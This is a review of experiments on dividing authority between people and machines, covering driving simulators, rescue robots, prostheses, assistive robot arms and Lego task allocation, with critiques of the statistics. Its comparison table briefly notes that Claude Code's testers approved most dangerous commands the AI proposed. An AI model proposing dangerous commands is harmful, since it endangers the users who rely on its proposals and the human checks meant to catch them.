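The driving experiment began as a master's project in 2020. Rothfuß reported it in full in 2022, and Rothfus, Worner and colleagues (2023) published a journal version, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy*.

Thirty-three people, 27 of them men, each made four trips in a simulated car that steered itself. They had to cross a grid of 12 by 8 junctions from corner to corner as quickly as possible, and at each junction they and the car chose between left, right and straight on. A clear block took 14.5 seconds to drive. Another car in the way added 3.6 seconds, a van 7.3, a bus 14.5 and a lorry 29.

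The driver knew these delays but could see the traffic only at the next junction. The machine had traffic data for the whole grid, but its data on the next junction were sometimes false, as if its sensors were out of date. The fastest route had 17 junctions, and the machine had false data at 6 of them. Driver and machine had strong opposing preferences at 6 of the 17 junctions, only one of the two had a strong preference at 8, and both preferred the same direction at the other 3.

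A hypothetical junction shows what each partner could contribute. A vehicle blocks the left turn, which adds a delay of 4 steps if it is a bus or 8 if it is a lorry, where each step is 3.6 seconds. The road straight ahead is clear, but taking it adds 5 steps later in the trip, a delay that only the machine can predict.

| Vehicle on the left | Has the machine detected it? | Driver prefers | Machine prefers | Better choice |
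|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | No | Straight on, by 8 | Left, by 5 | Straight on, by 3 |
| Bus | No | Straight on, by 4 | Left, by 5 | Left, by 1 |
| Bus | Yes | Straight on, by 4 | Left, by 1 | Left, by 1 |

If the machine has not detected the bus, each partner has information about only half of the costs, and the one with more at stake is right. A negotiation in which partners hold out longer when they have more at stake would therefore lead to the better direction. If the machine has detected the bus, its decision already accounts for everything the driver knows, so the driver is wrong despite still having more at stake.

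Every trip followed the same routine. After a three-second countdown, the driver picked a direction on a touchscreen, and the machine immediately displayed its own choice. If the two differed, either partner could add further choices until the car reached the junction, up to 9 seconds later. Only the machine's behaviour in a dispute changed from trip to trip:

- Human lead: the machine accepted the driver's choice without resistance.
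- Machine lead: the machine kept to its own choice.
- Negotiation: the machine gave way on a schedule, and the driver's choice stood if they hadn't agreed in time.
- War of attrition: the machine gave way once holding out cost more than it was worth, but its own choice stood if they hadn't agreed in time.

The drivers didn't know which design they were using. They crossed the same grid each time, but the researchers rotated the map so that nobody would recognise it, and varied the order of the designs.

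### Faster trips and happier drivers

Both joint designs, negotiation and the war of attrition, led to less extra travel time than either human lead or machine lead. Drivers also found them more satisfying, reliable and intuitive. Rothfuß uses the reliability rating, which came from a single question on a five-point scale, as the measure of trust.

Rothfuß presents the travel times in a chart rather than as averages, so the clearest guide to the size of the differences is the Kruskal-Wallis test. It ranks all the trips and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are, giving a number called *H*. The 33 participants made four trips each, so dividing *H* by 131, one less than the number of trips, gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. The table compares the two joint designs with the two leader designs, and any *H* above 3.84 counts as significant.

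| Measure | *H* | Share of variation | Better rated or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra travel time | 72.1 | 55% | Joint designs |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 64% | Joint designs |
| Reliability | 52.5 | 40% | Joint designs |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 18% | Joint designs |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 6% | Leader designs |

The differences in travel time and satisfaction are very large for an experiment of this kind. The difference in transparency is small and arises mainly because drivers rated human lead as more transparent than either joint design. That makes sense, because under human lead the driver always knew whose choice would go ahead.

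Drivers were no more satisfied when they led than when the machine led. When the machine led, they described it as "too dominant", and when they led, they complained that it was "taking no responsibility". With the joint designs, they noticed its "will to compromise" and its "good proposals".

### How far to trust the numbers

The same people drove with all four designs, but the Kruskal-Wallis test is meant for groups of different people. A better test would compare each driver's trips with one another. The mistake probably didn't create the main results, because a driver who is quick with one design is likely to be quick with the others too, and a test that doesn't account for this usually makes real differences harder to detect. The mistake matters more for results close to the significance threshold.

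One of these is the comparison between human lead and machine lead. Their travel times differ significantly in the results table (*p* = 0.042), but Rothfuß writes in the discussion that they did not, and takes this as a sign that the machine-lead design was a fair competitor. The table doesn't support that argument. Rothfuß also describes human lead as significantly more transparent than all the other designs, but the difference from machine lead was not significant (*p* = 0.304).

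The travel-time figures contain another error. Rothfuß reports an *H* of 72.1 for joint designs against leader designs, and 64.8 for all four designs compared separately. Splitting groups into smaller ones can't lower *H* if the data are the same, so at least one figure must be wrong. If 64.8 is correct, the joint designs account for at most 49% of the variation in travel time instead of 55%, which is still a large share.

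The thesis says that the experiment "evidently reveals" people's preference for machines that are equal partners. In the journal article's abstract, Rothfus and colleagues conclude more cautiously that it "may be beneficial" to design machines this way.

### Why the joint designs won

Rothfuß designed the task so that neither partner could always outperform the other. This was a sensible way to test whether a pair can combine what each partner knows, but it doesn't show what happens when one partner is nearly always right.

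After every decision, the screen also showed how much time the pair had lost compared with the best choice, so participants could learn when the machine's proposals were worth accepting. Berger and colleagues' analysis of human-AI experiments also suggests that people make better use of a machine when they learn the right answers as they go. Real drivers, however, rarely find out how long the other road would have taken.

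The running score probably influenced the ratings too. Satisfaction followed performance closely, with an average correlation of −0.81 between extra travel time and satisfaction. Drivers may have liked the joint designs because the machine compromised, or because the score showed them they were doing well. An experiment that hid the score from some drivers could distinguish these explanations.

The machine-lead design may also have got worse ratings than machine lead deserves, because the car asked the driver for a direction at every junction and then ignored the answer if it differed from the car's choice. Taxi passengers who leave the route to the driver have no say either, but they don't have to give pointless directions at every junction.

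If the partners hadn't agreed by the deadline, the driver decided under negotiation and the machine decided under the war of attrition. Yet these two joint designs showed no significant difference in travel time or in any of the four ratings. This suggests that whether a machine can concede during a dispute may matter more than who decides at the end of it.

However, the fallback rule can matter only if pairs reach the deadline without agreeing. Rothfuß recommends counting how often each partner concedes, but for this experiment reports neither that count nor the number of disputes that ran out of time. If nearly all disputes ended before the deadline, the two designs would have performed alike whatever the fallback rule. The drivers also had only one trip with each design to learn what happened at the deadline.

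### The missing adviser

The experiment had no separate decision-support condition. Rothfuß argues that the choices were too clear for advice to help. But the driver lacked information about traffic beyond the next junction, which a navigation system provides.

In the human-lead condition, the machine showed the driver its preferred direction, a basic form of advice, but not how much time that direction would save or what the machine had assumed about the next junction. If the display had read "left: clear, and 5 steps shorter afterwards", a driver who could see a lorry on the left would have gone straight on, and one who could see a bus would have turned left. If the display had already included the bus, the driver would have known not to count it again. Advice like this would have led to the right choice in all three cases in the invented example, while a negotiation won by the partner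 with more at stake gets one of them wrong.

The joint designs also gave drivers more information than human lead did. When the machine conceded, drivers learned its second choice, and the time it took to concede gave them some idea of how much worse that choice was. Under human lead, the machine gave way at once, so drivers learned neither. The joint designs may therefore have done better because they revealed more, rather than because they gave the machine more authority. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a human-lead design that displays the machine's full ranking.

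The machine's resistance was also a poor guide to how much was at stake. The software scored directions on a relative scale, so it resisted a loss of 4 seconds as firmly as a loss of 40 if each lay halfway between the best and worst options. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a machine can convey the stakes by how long it resists.

### A robot that asks before it takes over

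For the rescue-robot experiment, Rothfuß worked with the Birmingham group that had built EMICS, the software that switches a robot between manual and automatic driving when the robot falls behind the expected pace. They added a negotiation step. To change modes, the new version opened a negotiation on the operator's screen, with a bar that showed the time left. The operator had to go through the same process to take control.

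Ten experienced operators each completed a simulated search with both versions. Sensor noise slowed the automatic driving in one area, and a series of sums distracted the operator in another. In two other areas, operators had to leave the planned route to inspect red balls around a victim. EMICS treated these detours as poor driving.

| Measure | EMICS | Negotiating version | Operators who did better / the same / worse with negotiation |
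|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 238 s | 231 s | 6 / 1 / 3 |
| Total collisions | 18 | 8 | 7 / 3 / 0 |
| Average workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 | 8 / 0 / 2 |

Rothfuß gives only descriptive statistics because the sample was small, but lists every operator's results. We can therefore run a sign test, which counts only how many operators improved and how many got worse. It gives *p* = 0.016 for collisions, 0.11 for workload and 0.51 for time. The evidence for fewer collisions is fairly good for a sample of ten, but the difference in time could easily be chance.

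The collisions also happened when the theory predicts. Of the 18 collisions with EMICS, 12 occurred while the operator and software were overriding each other, whereas 1 of the 8 with the negotiating version occurred during a negotiation. The two versions had almost the same number of other collisions, 6 and 7. Disagreements were still common, with 7.1 successful negotiations per run compared with 8.7 conflicts under EMICS. Negotiation mainly made them less dangerous, because the robot no longer changed modes while the operator was steering around an obstacle.

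This may not have been an equal partnership, because an operator who kept insisting would always have won before the four seconds ran out. The software gave the current mode a value between 0 and 1 that fell as the robot lost pace, and gave the other mode a fixed value of 0.8, so the difference could never be more than 0.8. Under the concession schedule, the software holds out for the full four seconds only if the difference is 1. The experiment compared software that takes control without asking with software that asks and eventually backs down, and a simple request for consent might have prevented as many collisions.

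The operators' comments suggest a similar change. Eight of the ten found EMICS more intrusive, and six found the negotiating version more transparent, while one found only EMICS transparent. But at least four wanted control as soon as they asked for it. A robot could hand over control immediately when asked, and still negotiate before taking it. Other operators wanted the robot to recognize that they were looking for the balls, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate so often. One warned that an operator concentrating on the task might not notice that a negotiation has started.

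### Other ways to avoid the conflict

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with new participants, but researchers have found other ways to reduce conflicts over control. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a version of EMICS that uses the operator's state and a fixed hierarchy to decide whether to switch. This version led to fewer conflicts and collisions than the original, without any negotiation.

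In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (2023), Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, a team that included members of the Karlsruhe and Birmingham groups, tried to prevent disagreements by having the software plan ahead. For each stretch of ground, it chose the driving mode in which the robot had worked best under similar conditions in earlier simulations. The researchers told participants that neither the human nor the software had the final say, and each participant drove with both this version and EMICS.

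Among the 14 people with usable results, conflicts fell from 6.4 per run to 2.2. The runs didn't get faster, averaging 178 seconds with the new version and 171 with EMICS, a difference that could be chance. Participants also answered a side task more slowly, in 10.4 seconds instead of 7.9, probably because the software left them driving manually for longer. Nine of the 14 still preferred the new version, and one preferred EMICS.

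Ramesh and colleagues used statistical tests designed to compare the same people under two conditions, so their statistics are sounder than those of the driving experiment. However, they told their software in advance which kind of difficulty to expect in each area, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real disaster.

*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared sharing control with taking turns when steering a telepresence robot, which lets someone look around a distant place. Two experiments, one with an extra mental task, found no significant difference in efficiency or effort. People who preferred taking turns often said that it gave them more control, while many found that shared control needed less correction. Neither arrangement involved negotiation, but the result suggests that having both partners take part all the time doesn't automatically improve performance.

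### Negotiation since 2023

The Karlsruhe group's later negotiation studies use simulated people. In *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024) had their hospital robot estimate a patient's stubbornness from the force on the robot's arm. They assume that patients become more stubborn the further the robot departs from the movement they want, but the published formula gives a patient pushing with full force the highest score when the robot is already moving as the patient wants, and a score of zero when it is moving as differently as it can.

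*Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid* (Schneider, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a robot arm that helps people out of bed. The simulated person's desired path was up to 13 cm away from the robot's planned path. The person exerted 15.6 newton-seconds of effort with negotiation, compared with 27 to 29 when each push bent the path directly.

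But the simulated person pushed harder the further the arm was from where they wanted it, so the effort score mostly measures how quickly the robot gave way, and a robot that yielded faster would have scored better. The researchers expect that one partner will most likely need final authority when safety is at stake or time is short.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared people and AI as leaders in office work. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and in others ChatGPT led the work. Teams with an AI assistant did better than those with an AI leader, but not better than teams without AI. No team had an AI as an equal partner, and the ranking could change with a stronger model.

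In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction* (2024), Stampf, Colley and colleagues let passengers argue with an automated car in ordinary language. The passengers preferred a car that adapted how it communicated with them, but often tried to outsmart it.

Drivers in the Karlsruhe simulator had little reason to do that, because the instructions gave them the same goal as the car, to arrive as early as possible. They disagreed about the facts of the traffic, and every dispute had a right answer. A passenger who wants the scenic route, or wants the car to break the speed limit, disagrees with the car about the goal. In that kind of dispute, a partner may hold out longer without knowing anything the other has missed.

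## Which division copes best when one partner is wrong?

The Karlsruhe driving results are totals for whole trips, so they don't show whether a design did well by catching the driver's mistakes or the car's. This matters because protecting against one partner's mistakes often exposes the task to the other's. A motor strong enough to overpower a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian can also overpower a driver who has noticed one that the sensors missed.

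### Obstacles that only one partner can detect

In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues tested this trade-off by hiding some obstacles from the driver and others from the automation. Eleven people, ten of them men, steered a simulated vehicle along a winding track at a fixed 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles on the centre line, which came into view 40 metres ahead, leaving about 4 seconds to react. Two never appeared on the driver's screen (human faults), and two others were missing from the automation's data (machine faults). The drivers knew how many obstacles were hidden from each partner, but not which ones.

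The experiment compared five modes:

- Manual: the driver steered alone.
- Automatic: the automation steered alone.
- Autopilot: the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
- Active Safety: the driver steered, but the automation took over the wheel when it predicted a collision, and let go after passing the obstacle.
- Haptic shared control: both steered all the time, and the driver could overpower the motor.

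Alone, each partner avoided every obstacle it could detect and hit every one it couldn't. A perfect team would therefore have hit none.

| Design | Hits, hidden from driver | Hits, hidden from automation | Hits, detectable by both | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 3 of 198 | 22 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 5 of 198 | 10 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 198 | 6 of 330 |

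Active Safety did badly on human faults, which it was meant to prevent. Drivers who saw an empty road often held on to the wheel when it began to turn, and either hit the obstacle or narrowly missed it. The automation had the authority to steer but not enough control to do so. In a car with no fixed link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, it could have steered anyway.

Autopilot's weakness was machine faults, although drivers using it hit an obstacle only once. They had to realise that the automation had missed the obstacle and then press the button. On average, they began to swerve 8.3 metres before the obstacle, later than under haptic shared control (9.7 metres) or Active Safety (11.0 metres), and they swerved wider.

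Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control performed best overall. It produced significantly smaller swerves than the other two shared designs, and it was never significantly worse than either for any type of fault. They attribute this to the driver staying involved, since neither partner had to take over after the other had been doing all the steering.

The collision counts support a weaker conclusion, because haptic shared control and Autopilot each led to 5 hits on the 132 obstacles hidden from one partner. Haptic shared control led to fewer hits only on obstacles that both partners could detect, and the overall difference in hits between the three designs wasn't statistically significant.

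Sharing control also seems to have caused some collisions. Drivers steering alone hit none of the 264 obstacles they could see, while drivers using the three shared designs hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both partners could detect. If those 9 hits had been spread at random across all 858 obstacles, the chance of none falling in the manual runs would be about 4%.

The drivers expected frequent faults, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would react if their car failed once a year. All the automation's faults were failures to act, and it never swerved to avoid something that wasn't there.

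In a later study, George and colleagues tested a more active machine fault, in which the automation steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning in every automated trial. Drivers reacted sooner and had a longer time to collision under haptic shared control than under authority switching. George and colleagues defined the driver's reaction differently in the two designs, so time to collision is the fairer comparison. That result supports the 2020 finding that drivers correct a faulty machine earlier if they are already steering with it, but the study didn't test human faults.

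### An artificial hand that undoes corrections

Having the person and the machine act at the same time worked much worse in an experiment with an artificial hand. In *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* (2021), Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues fitted the hand to the left forearms of ten able-bodied people, who used it to grasp a box or a cylinder. The participants could rotate the wrist, bend it, or open and close the hand, but only one at a time. Software could also rotate and bend the wrist to suit the object.

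The researchers compared three ways of combining the user's commands with the software's. In the sequential design, a form of authority switching, any command from the user switched the software off until 1.5 seconds after the last command. In the simultaneous design, the software moved the other parts of the hand only while the user was moving one part. In the continuous design, the software was always active except on the part the user was moving.

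All three designs were faster than manual control when the software was accurate. The researchers then secretly shifted the software's target wrist angles by 30° or 60°. The errors added a median of 3.1 seconds to a grasp in the sequential design, 6.3 in the simultaneous one and 9.1 in the continuous one. With the 60° error, all three were slower than manual control.

The extra time came largely from repeated corrections. Suppose the user rotates the wrist to the correct angle and then starts to bend it. In the simultaneous design, the software then takes over the rotation and turns the wrist back towards the wrong angle. At its top speed of 78° per second, it can undo a 60° correction in less than a second. In the sequential design, the software stays off while the user bends the wrist or closes the hand, so the earlier correction lasts.

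This helps explain why the driving and prosthesis results differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues' automation planned each new path from the current position of the steering wheel, so the driver's correction changed the plan, whereas the prosthesis software kept returning to the same wrong target. The prosthesis experiment also tested only machine errors, and switching the software off whenever the user acts would not protect against the user's errors.

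### An oncoming car

*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2022) deals mainly with human error. Thirteen drivers followed a lorry at 70 km/h on a simulated two-way road and tried to overtake it as often as they safely could. Sometimes an oncoming car appeared, leaving them too little time to finish overtaking.

With standard driver assistance, the automation released the steering when the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, and gave no steering help during the overtake. The shared-control version released it only if the view ahead was long enough and there was time to pass. If an oncoming car got too close, its motor pushed the driver back towards the right-hand lane with a force that grew with the risk and could overpower the driver.

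| Outcome | Standard assistance | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses (under 0.5 seconds from a collision) | 7 | 1 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Aborted overtakes in which the car left its lane | almost 70% | 48% |

Drivers stayed at least 1.5 seconds from a collision in about 97% of attempts with shared control, around 20 percentage points more than with standard assistance. Both crashes happened after the car had passed the lorry, when the driver hadn't kept up enough speed. The shared-control system corrected only the steering, so it couldn't help with speed.

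Marcano and colleagues compared a system that intervenes with one that doesn't, so the benefit may have come from the intervention rather than from sharing control. When the risk was high, their system worked much like one in which the machine makes the final decision. They also didn't test what happens if the system blocks a safe overtake because it detects a car that isn't there.

### A simulation that assumes an accurate machine

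Provan and Sohége (2018), in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, simulated a double lane change with two control programs, one of which stood in for the human. They compared four rules:

- "Leader-follower": the two programs took turns every second. Despite the name, this is closer to authority switching.
- Switching: a supervisor that knew the correct path let the human steer unless it predicted a collision or a deviation of more than 0.2 metres.
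- Human-dominant blending: the human had most of the control, and the machine's share grew as the car strayed from the path.
- Machine-dominant blending: the machine had most of the control, and the human's share grew as the car strayed.

When the human gave no input, switching and human-dominant blending followed the path poorly, while the other two rules were only slightly affected. When the human steered towards a collision, all four rules avoided it, but machine-dominant blending was the smoothest and most accurate. It also did slightly better than the others after the researchers disturbed the dominant partner's signal for one second. A half-second delay in the final steering command was catastrophic under every rule.

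These results follow largely from the weights. With an error of 0.1 on the scale used for blending, the machine-dominant rule gives the human only 10% of the control, so the human's mistakes barely matter. A human steering correctly would also start with almost no influence if the machine were heading for a collision. Provan and Sohége acknowledge that their recommendation to give the machine primary control depends on the machine being accurate.

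They also set out to compare partners who shared a goal with partners whose goals conflicted. But the two programs had the same path to follow and differed only slightly in how they weighed position and direction. When the simulated human went wrong, it was because it failed to respond or steered badly, not because it had a different destination.

### Robots that yield when they are unreliable

Two studies from 2026 tested ways to handle robots that often fail. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 people helped a robot arm with tasks such as stacking cups. The robot's software succeeded only 8.3% of the time on its own. All three shared-control designs let the software work alone while the person did nothing, but they differed in what happened when the person moved the controller.

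| Rule while the person is acting | Success in simulation | Success with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Person has full control (takeover) | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| No machine help | 44.0% | 34.5% |

A machine that usually failed was still useful, because it could do part of the work once a person had corrected its course. Equal blending gave no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required the person to move steadily against the software. The agreement rule gives the person more than 99% of the control when the two commands are directly opposed, but only half when they are at right angles. Zhou and colleagues warn that this equal split could steer the arm into an obstacle.

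Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, had the software estimate its own reliability. It generates several plans for the same moment, and its capability score falls if they scatter or jerk about. The machine's share of control is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = 5(αβ − 0.4) − δ

Here α is the software's confidence in its estimate of what the person wants, β is its capability score, and δ measures how far the two commands disagree. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the commands agree, the machine gets 25% of the control. A rule that ignores β would give it 92%, even though a machine can correctly identify what the person wants and still be unable to do it.

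Twelve people used the robot for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They succeeded in 83% of trials under manual control, 10% with equal blending, 44% with the rule that ignores capability and 92% with the full rule. The clearest result is that the first two blending rules greatly reduced success. The full rule beat manual control by only about 4 trials out of 48, and everyone did the manual trials first, so practice may explain the difference. A score based on how scattered the machine's plans are would also fail to detect that a machine is consistently wrong.

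*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) found in F-16 simulations that bad assistance can distort the measurements meant to limit it. Suppose a system gives the machine more authority when the pilot seems overloaded. If faulty assistance makes the aircraft harder to fly, the pilot works harder, and the system could then give the machine even more authority.

### Why the results differ

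Part of the explanation is whether the task is continuous or discrete. When steering around an obstacle, both partners can keep making small adjustments without a handover. A grasp depends on reaching a particular wrist position, and once the person has found it, further help can only move the wrist away from it. The complexity of the surroundings may matter too. In their debate about driving, de Winter and colleagues agreed that shared control does better in moderately complex environments and switching does better in simple ones.

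Time also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues' drivers had about 4 seconds, enough for a late button press to prevent most collisions. *Sharing but Not Caring* tested a slower telepresence robot that couldn't detect toxic pools, and found no significant difference in exposure between sharing control and switching, perhaps because users had time to steer around the pools either way. But shared control doesn't help everyone when time is very short. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested a gradual handover with 32 drivers. The handover improved safety overall, but when another vehicle braked suddenly, it widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it more demanding.

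It also matters whether the partner who is wrong can find out. Marcano and colleagues' drivers could see the oncoming car soon after the wheel began to resist, so they had a reason to give way. Under Active Safety, the obstacle stayed invisible, and the automation's push was the driver's only evidence of it. The machine can also use signs of the human's state. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), a simulator adjusted the machine's authority according to the driver's forearm muscle activity. With this adaptive authority, the 18 participants had a lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane than with fixed authority or manual steering, whether or not they were distracted.

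Conflicting goals are harder to test because there may be no neutral measure of success. In a simulation of blended steering, *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) found that a driver who wanted to avoid an obstacle had to steer harder as the machine's share of control increased. The prosthesis experiment is the nearest equivalent with people, since software with a different target grasp would behave much like software with a 60° error. But the researchers counted only the user's grasp as correct, so they didn't test whether any design could produce an acceptable compromise.

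The table combines these results with evidence on the other designs. The results come from very different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the designs.

| Design | Human is wrong | Machine is wrong | Goals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead | No evidence from these comparisons; the error stands by design | Claude Code's testers approved most dangerous commands | No evidence |
| Machine takes over in emergencies | 29% of hidden obstacles hit, because drivers held on to the wheel | No hits when the machine missed an obstacle; no evidence here on false interventions | No evidence |
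| Decision support | Doctors often rejected the AI's good corrections | Doctors usually kept their own correct answers | No evidence |
| Authority switching, started by the human | 6% of hidden obstacles hit under Autopilot | 2% hit, with late and wide swerves; least time lost with the prosthesis | Indirect evidence from the prosthesis |
| Shared control | 5% of hidden obstacles hit; 97% of overtaking attempts safe when the motor could overpower the driver | 3% of missed obstacles hit; more time lost with the prosthesis | More effort for the driver, in simulation |
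| Equal authority | No separate results | No separate results | Simulations only, with partners programmed to compromise |

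## Which division do people trust and accept?

A design that handles errors well helps only people who are willing to use it. Studies of which designs people prefer seem to conflict. In one experiment, people building Lego models wanted a robot to assign the work. In another, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied steering a robot arm themselves than letting it work alone. These findings are hard to reconcile partly because "trust" often refers to several different reactions.

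### Trust, reliance and the sense of agency

| Reaction | What it is | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence that the machine will do what the person expects | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | Actually depending on the machine | How often people follow its advice or stop checking it |
| Acceptance | Willingness to use the machine at all | How many choose it when they could refuse |
| Satisfaction | How much people liked working with it | Ratings afterwards |
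| Sense of agency | The feeling of causing what happens | Questionnaires, or judgments of time |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review research that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it influences. One can occur without the other. For example, a nurse may distrust a drug-dosing program and still follow it because the hospital requires it. Some researchers also measure trust by how well the skin conducts electricity, which drops when people are calm. This measure can mislead, because a calm driver may be bored rather than trusting.

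The sense of agency is harder to measure. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) distinguishes judging that you caused something from feeling that you did. Researchers can measure the judgment with a questionnaire. To measure the feeling, psychologists ask people to estimate the delay between their action and its result. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the result.

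Trusting a machine more helps only when the machine is more likely than the person to be right. Suppose a driver makes the right choice 80% of the time, and a car makes it 90% of the time on dry roads but only 60% in snow. Over 50 decisions in each condition, a driver who never follows the car gets 80 right. One who always follows it gets 45 + 30 = 75, and one who follows it only on dry roads gets 45 + 40 = 85. An advertising campaign that persuaded the first driver to trust the car everywhere would reduce the number of correct decisions from 80 to 75.

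People don't always rely more on better algorithms. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), participants forecast share prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast. On average, they relied on good and poor algorithms to about the same extent.

### A robot that assigns the work

The best-known evidence that people like to hand over authority comes from Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues' *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015). They set up a small factory in a laboratory. A participant, a robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, had to fetch and check eight kits of Lego parts and build a section of a model from each. The robot could only fetch, and took two minutes per kit.

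Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned every task. In another, the participant picked their own tasks and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned every task. In all three, the robot's scheduling software set the order of the tasks and signaled when to start, so participants never had complete authority.

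| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The team finished fastest when the robot assigned everything. More than four-fifths of the robot's advantage over the participant came from quicker planning. Participants planned for the whole team only once, with pen and paper, so practice or a better tool might have narrowed the gap.

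Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' experiment were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. They didn't tell participants their times, so speed could have affected these ratings only through how fast the work felt. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache", and another liked that the robot kept the team leader's ego out of the decisions. A minority disagreed, including one who found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Some suggested letting the robot assign tasks and people override it, which the experiment didn't include.

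Another 24 people then did the same work with a human in the robot's role. This person pretended to plan on paper while the software produced the real schedule. Handing over the planning saved participants several minutes, as it had with the robot, but only two questionnaire items differed significantly between the arrangements, both about how well the team had performed. Relief from planning is therefore probably not the whole reason people wanted the robot in charge. People valued the human colleague whether or not that person planned, but they may see a robot that fetches slowly and can't build as worth having only if it also plans.

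The participants were mostly students and young professionals with no job to lose to the robot, and each took part for 90 minutes. Factory workers might feel differently after a year of working with it. *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2024) cites research in which people preferred workplace robots to be equipment, and therefore less autonomous.

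### Better performance, less agency

In Collier and colleagues' experiment, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can. The software blended their commands with its own, giving the machine 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the control over direction. The arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick. As the machine's share rose, the arm took a shorter path, but people felt less in control of it.

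The shorter path is unsurprising, because the software was given the correct can as its target and always headed straight towards it. The correlation between path length and sense of agency was also moderate (0.52). Some people kept a reasonable sense of agency even when the machine had most of the control.

One explanation is that people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened. If someone pushes the joystick left and the robot arm moves forward, the mismatch weakens their sense of agency. There is no mismatch when the person and the software both steer forward, however large the machine's share of control. Collier and colleagues found that agency ratings were lower when the arm's direction differed more from the person's command. Drivers in George and colleagues' study felt less understood when they and the car turned the wheel against each other.

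This could explain why automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments in which automation increased it. In one from 2017, people credited themselves with an improvement even though they knew the machine had helped.

When participants could set the machine's share of control with a dial, they chose no assistance in only about 5% of trials and close to full assistance in 20%. The average setting was near 50% in just over half of trials, but the dial also started there, and most people didn't touch it during a trial.

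Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, tested a harder kind of control. Thirty healthy adults, in pairs, used brain signals and other inputs to make simulated kitchen robots bring them a meal and a drink. To choose between two options, they imagined a movement, and software estimated the choice from scalp electrodes. They could clench their jaw to cancel a wrong reading.

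In the most manual mode, participants steered the robot and selected objects with their eyes, then used brain signals to choose what to do with each object. In the shared mode, they looked at a destination and the robot drove there. In the automatic mode, they chose a meal and a drink with brain signals and the robot did everything else.

| Mode | Correct deliveries | Wrong items | Out of time | Average time |
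|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly manual | 2 of 15 | 3 | 10 | 483 s |
| Shared | 12 of 15 | 2 | 1 | 425 s |
| Automatic | 10 of 15 | 5 | 0 | 151 s |

Participants generally preferred the automatic mode and found it the least work. There was little evidence that it weakened their sense of agency. One of the two agency scores differed across the three modes overall (*p* = 0.046), but no two modes differed significantly, and the other score showed no effect.

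Manual control may have done little to increase people's sense of agency because it worked so badly. In tests before the task, the software read the brain signals correctly only 59% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People who often get something other than what they asked for have little reason to feel in control, even if the design formally leaves the decision to them.

### A small right to adjust

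Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied how much authority people need before they accept a machine. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100, from facts such as the student's favourite subject, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

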